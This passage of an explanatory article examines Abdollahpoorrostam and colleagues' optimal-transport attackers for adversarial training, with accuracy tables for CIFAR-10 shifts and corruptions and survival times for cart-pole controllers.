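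All the accuracies are far below the 84.97% of the leading network for this budget on RobustBench. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not try to build a state-of-the-art training pipeline, and they expect their attackers to combine well with other improvements. Nobody knows yet whether a seven-point gain at this level would hold with a larger network and millions of generated images. Someone with six times the computing time could also use it for a larger network and more generated images, which have produced the largest gains for fixed-budget training.

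Gradient masking probably does not explain the result, because the convex-network classifier's accuracy under PGD was 58.11%, only 0.4 points above its AutoAttack score. The gap for separate ascent was 3.55 points.

### How much wasted transport explains

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attribute the gains to the geometry of the attack, and the two most robust networks do have the smallest Monge gaps. But the measured gaps are tiny. For separate ascent, the estimated gap is 0.0008, an upper bound on the true gap. Multiplied by γ = 30, it accounts for a cross-entropy shortfall of at most 0.024.

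This is probably because different photographs lie far apart. If no image moves further than r, exchanging destinations can save transport only when two of the originals lie within 2r of each other. For r = 0.5 and pixel values between 0 and 1, their values would typically have to differ by less than 5 grey levels, which will rarely be true of two different photographs in a batch of 256. Moving an image to another photograph's destination is also unlikely to be worthwhile, because a jump of length 5 adds a penalty of 750, whereas a cross-entropy of 10 already means that the network gives the correct label a probability below 0.005%.

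Reassignment therefore probably changes very little on CIFAR-10, and some of its advantage may come from other differences in training. The runs with reassignment used 30 ascent steps instead of 20, and fixed step sizes that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues chose because they worked better than the automatic rule. The natural control would be separate ascent with the same number of steps and the same step sizes.

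The convex network's results support the same conclusion. Every version is cyclically monotone by construction, but robustness varied widely with the rank of the quadratic term, which limits how many directions that term can move an image in. With the smallest hidden layers, accuracy under PGD was 47.56% at rank 16 and 58.11% at rank 512. The unconstrained network reached 50.34%, so the convexity constraint did not help when the rank was low.

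The reason this attacker is so useful in training is unclear. Its quadratic term maps each image to a linear function of that image, and in a test at ranks 1 and 2 this term contributed more than ten times as much as the rest of the network. If this also holds at rank 512, training against a nearly linear map that is the same for all images prepares a classifier for AutoAttack better than training against PGD, which optimises the perturbation for each image separately. Comparing the mean loss minus penalty that each attacker achieves against the same fixed classifier would show whether the convex network is the stronger adversary.

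Another reason for doubt is that reassignment still did better than separate ascent in a regression experiment with a one-dimensional uncertain quantity, even though separate ascent with small enough steps is already cyclically monotone in one dimension. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude that reassignment also helps examples escape weak local maxima.

### New photographs and corrupted images

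One argument for training against a distributional adversary is that it may also protect against changes in the data that no attacker chose. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two later sets of photographs of the same ten classes. They also used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, simulated weather and other damage at five severity levels.

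| Attacker in training | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corruptions, average | Corruptions, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.12% | 83.14% | 81.92% | 68.41% |
| Fixed budget | 80.28% | 76.81% | 79.89% | 70.12% |
| Separate ascent | 80.27% | 76.16% | 79.20% | 69.74% |
| Sinkhorn | 80.20% | 76.48% | 79.41% | 70.09% |
| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao | 81.24% | 77.09% | 81.10% | 71.09% |
| Batch reassignment | 82.23% | 78.45% | 83.23% | 74.51% |
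| Convex network | 82.56% | 80.12% | 82.77% | 73.95% |

Ordinary training was best on new photographs by a clear margin. The convex network came second, but it lost 8.9 points between the original test set and CIFAR-10.1, compared with 6.0 for ordinary training. Robust training of either kind therefore gave no protection against this natural shift, which is unsurprising because different photographs are far apart in pixel distance.

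Corruptions are closer to what the attackers do, and the new methods helped on them. Reassignment beat ordinary training by 1.3 points on average and by 6.1 at the highest severity, and was slightly ahead of the convex network on both measures. Separate ascent and the fixed budget scored within a point of each other on every test in the table, so the penalty by itself gave no advantage on natural changes either.

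### Poles of different mass and length

Sinha and colleagues' cart-pole experiment had no fixed-budget controller, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues include one in their version. Their attacker changes the pole's mass and length within set ranges, and each controller trains on an equal mixture of ordinary and altered poles. The table shows results at γ = 1, measured as the mean number of steps before the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, capped at 1,000. The three altered environments lie outside the training conditions.

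| Attacker in training | Original | Heavy pole | Short pole | Strong gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
| Fixed budget | 345 | 286 | 240 | 244 |
| Separate ascent | 342 | 279 | 236 | 238 |
| Sinkhorn | 246 | 216 | 177 | 183 |
| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao | 435 | 338 | 276 | 287 |
| Batch reassignment | 570 | 426 | 342 | 340 |
| Convex network | 829 | 725 | 562 | 473 |

The fixed budget and separate ascent were again almost equal. The two leading methods ranked in the same order at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5.

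Reassignment is more likely to work as intended here than on images, because the attacker controls only two numbers. A batch of 64 poles therefore covers the range closely, and one pole's worst case is often within reach of another. The Monge gap fell from 0.02 with separate ascent to about one millionth with reassignment.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The ordinary controller lasted only 186 of 1,000 steps in the original environment, whereas Sinha and colleagues' lasted almost the full 400 in theirs. The 186-step controller had evidently not finished learning the task, so part of the convex network's lead may reflect faster learning. Most of that lead was already present before the physics changed. Under strong gravity, the convex-network controller's time fell by 43% and the ordinary controller's by 15%, but the convex-network controller still lasted three times as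 long.
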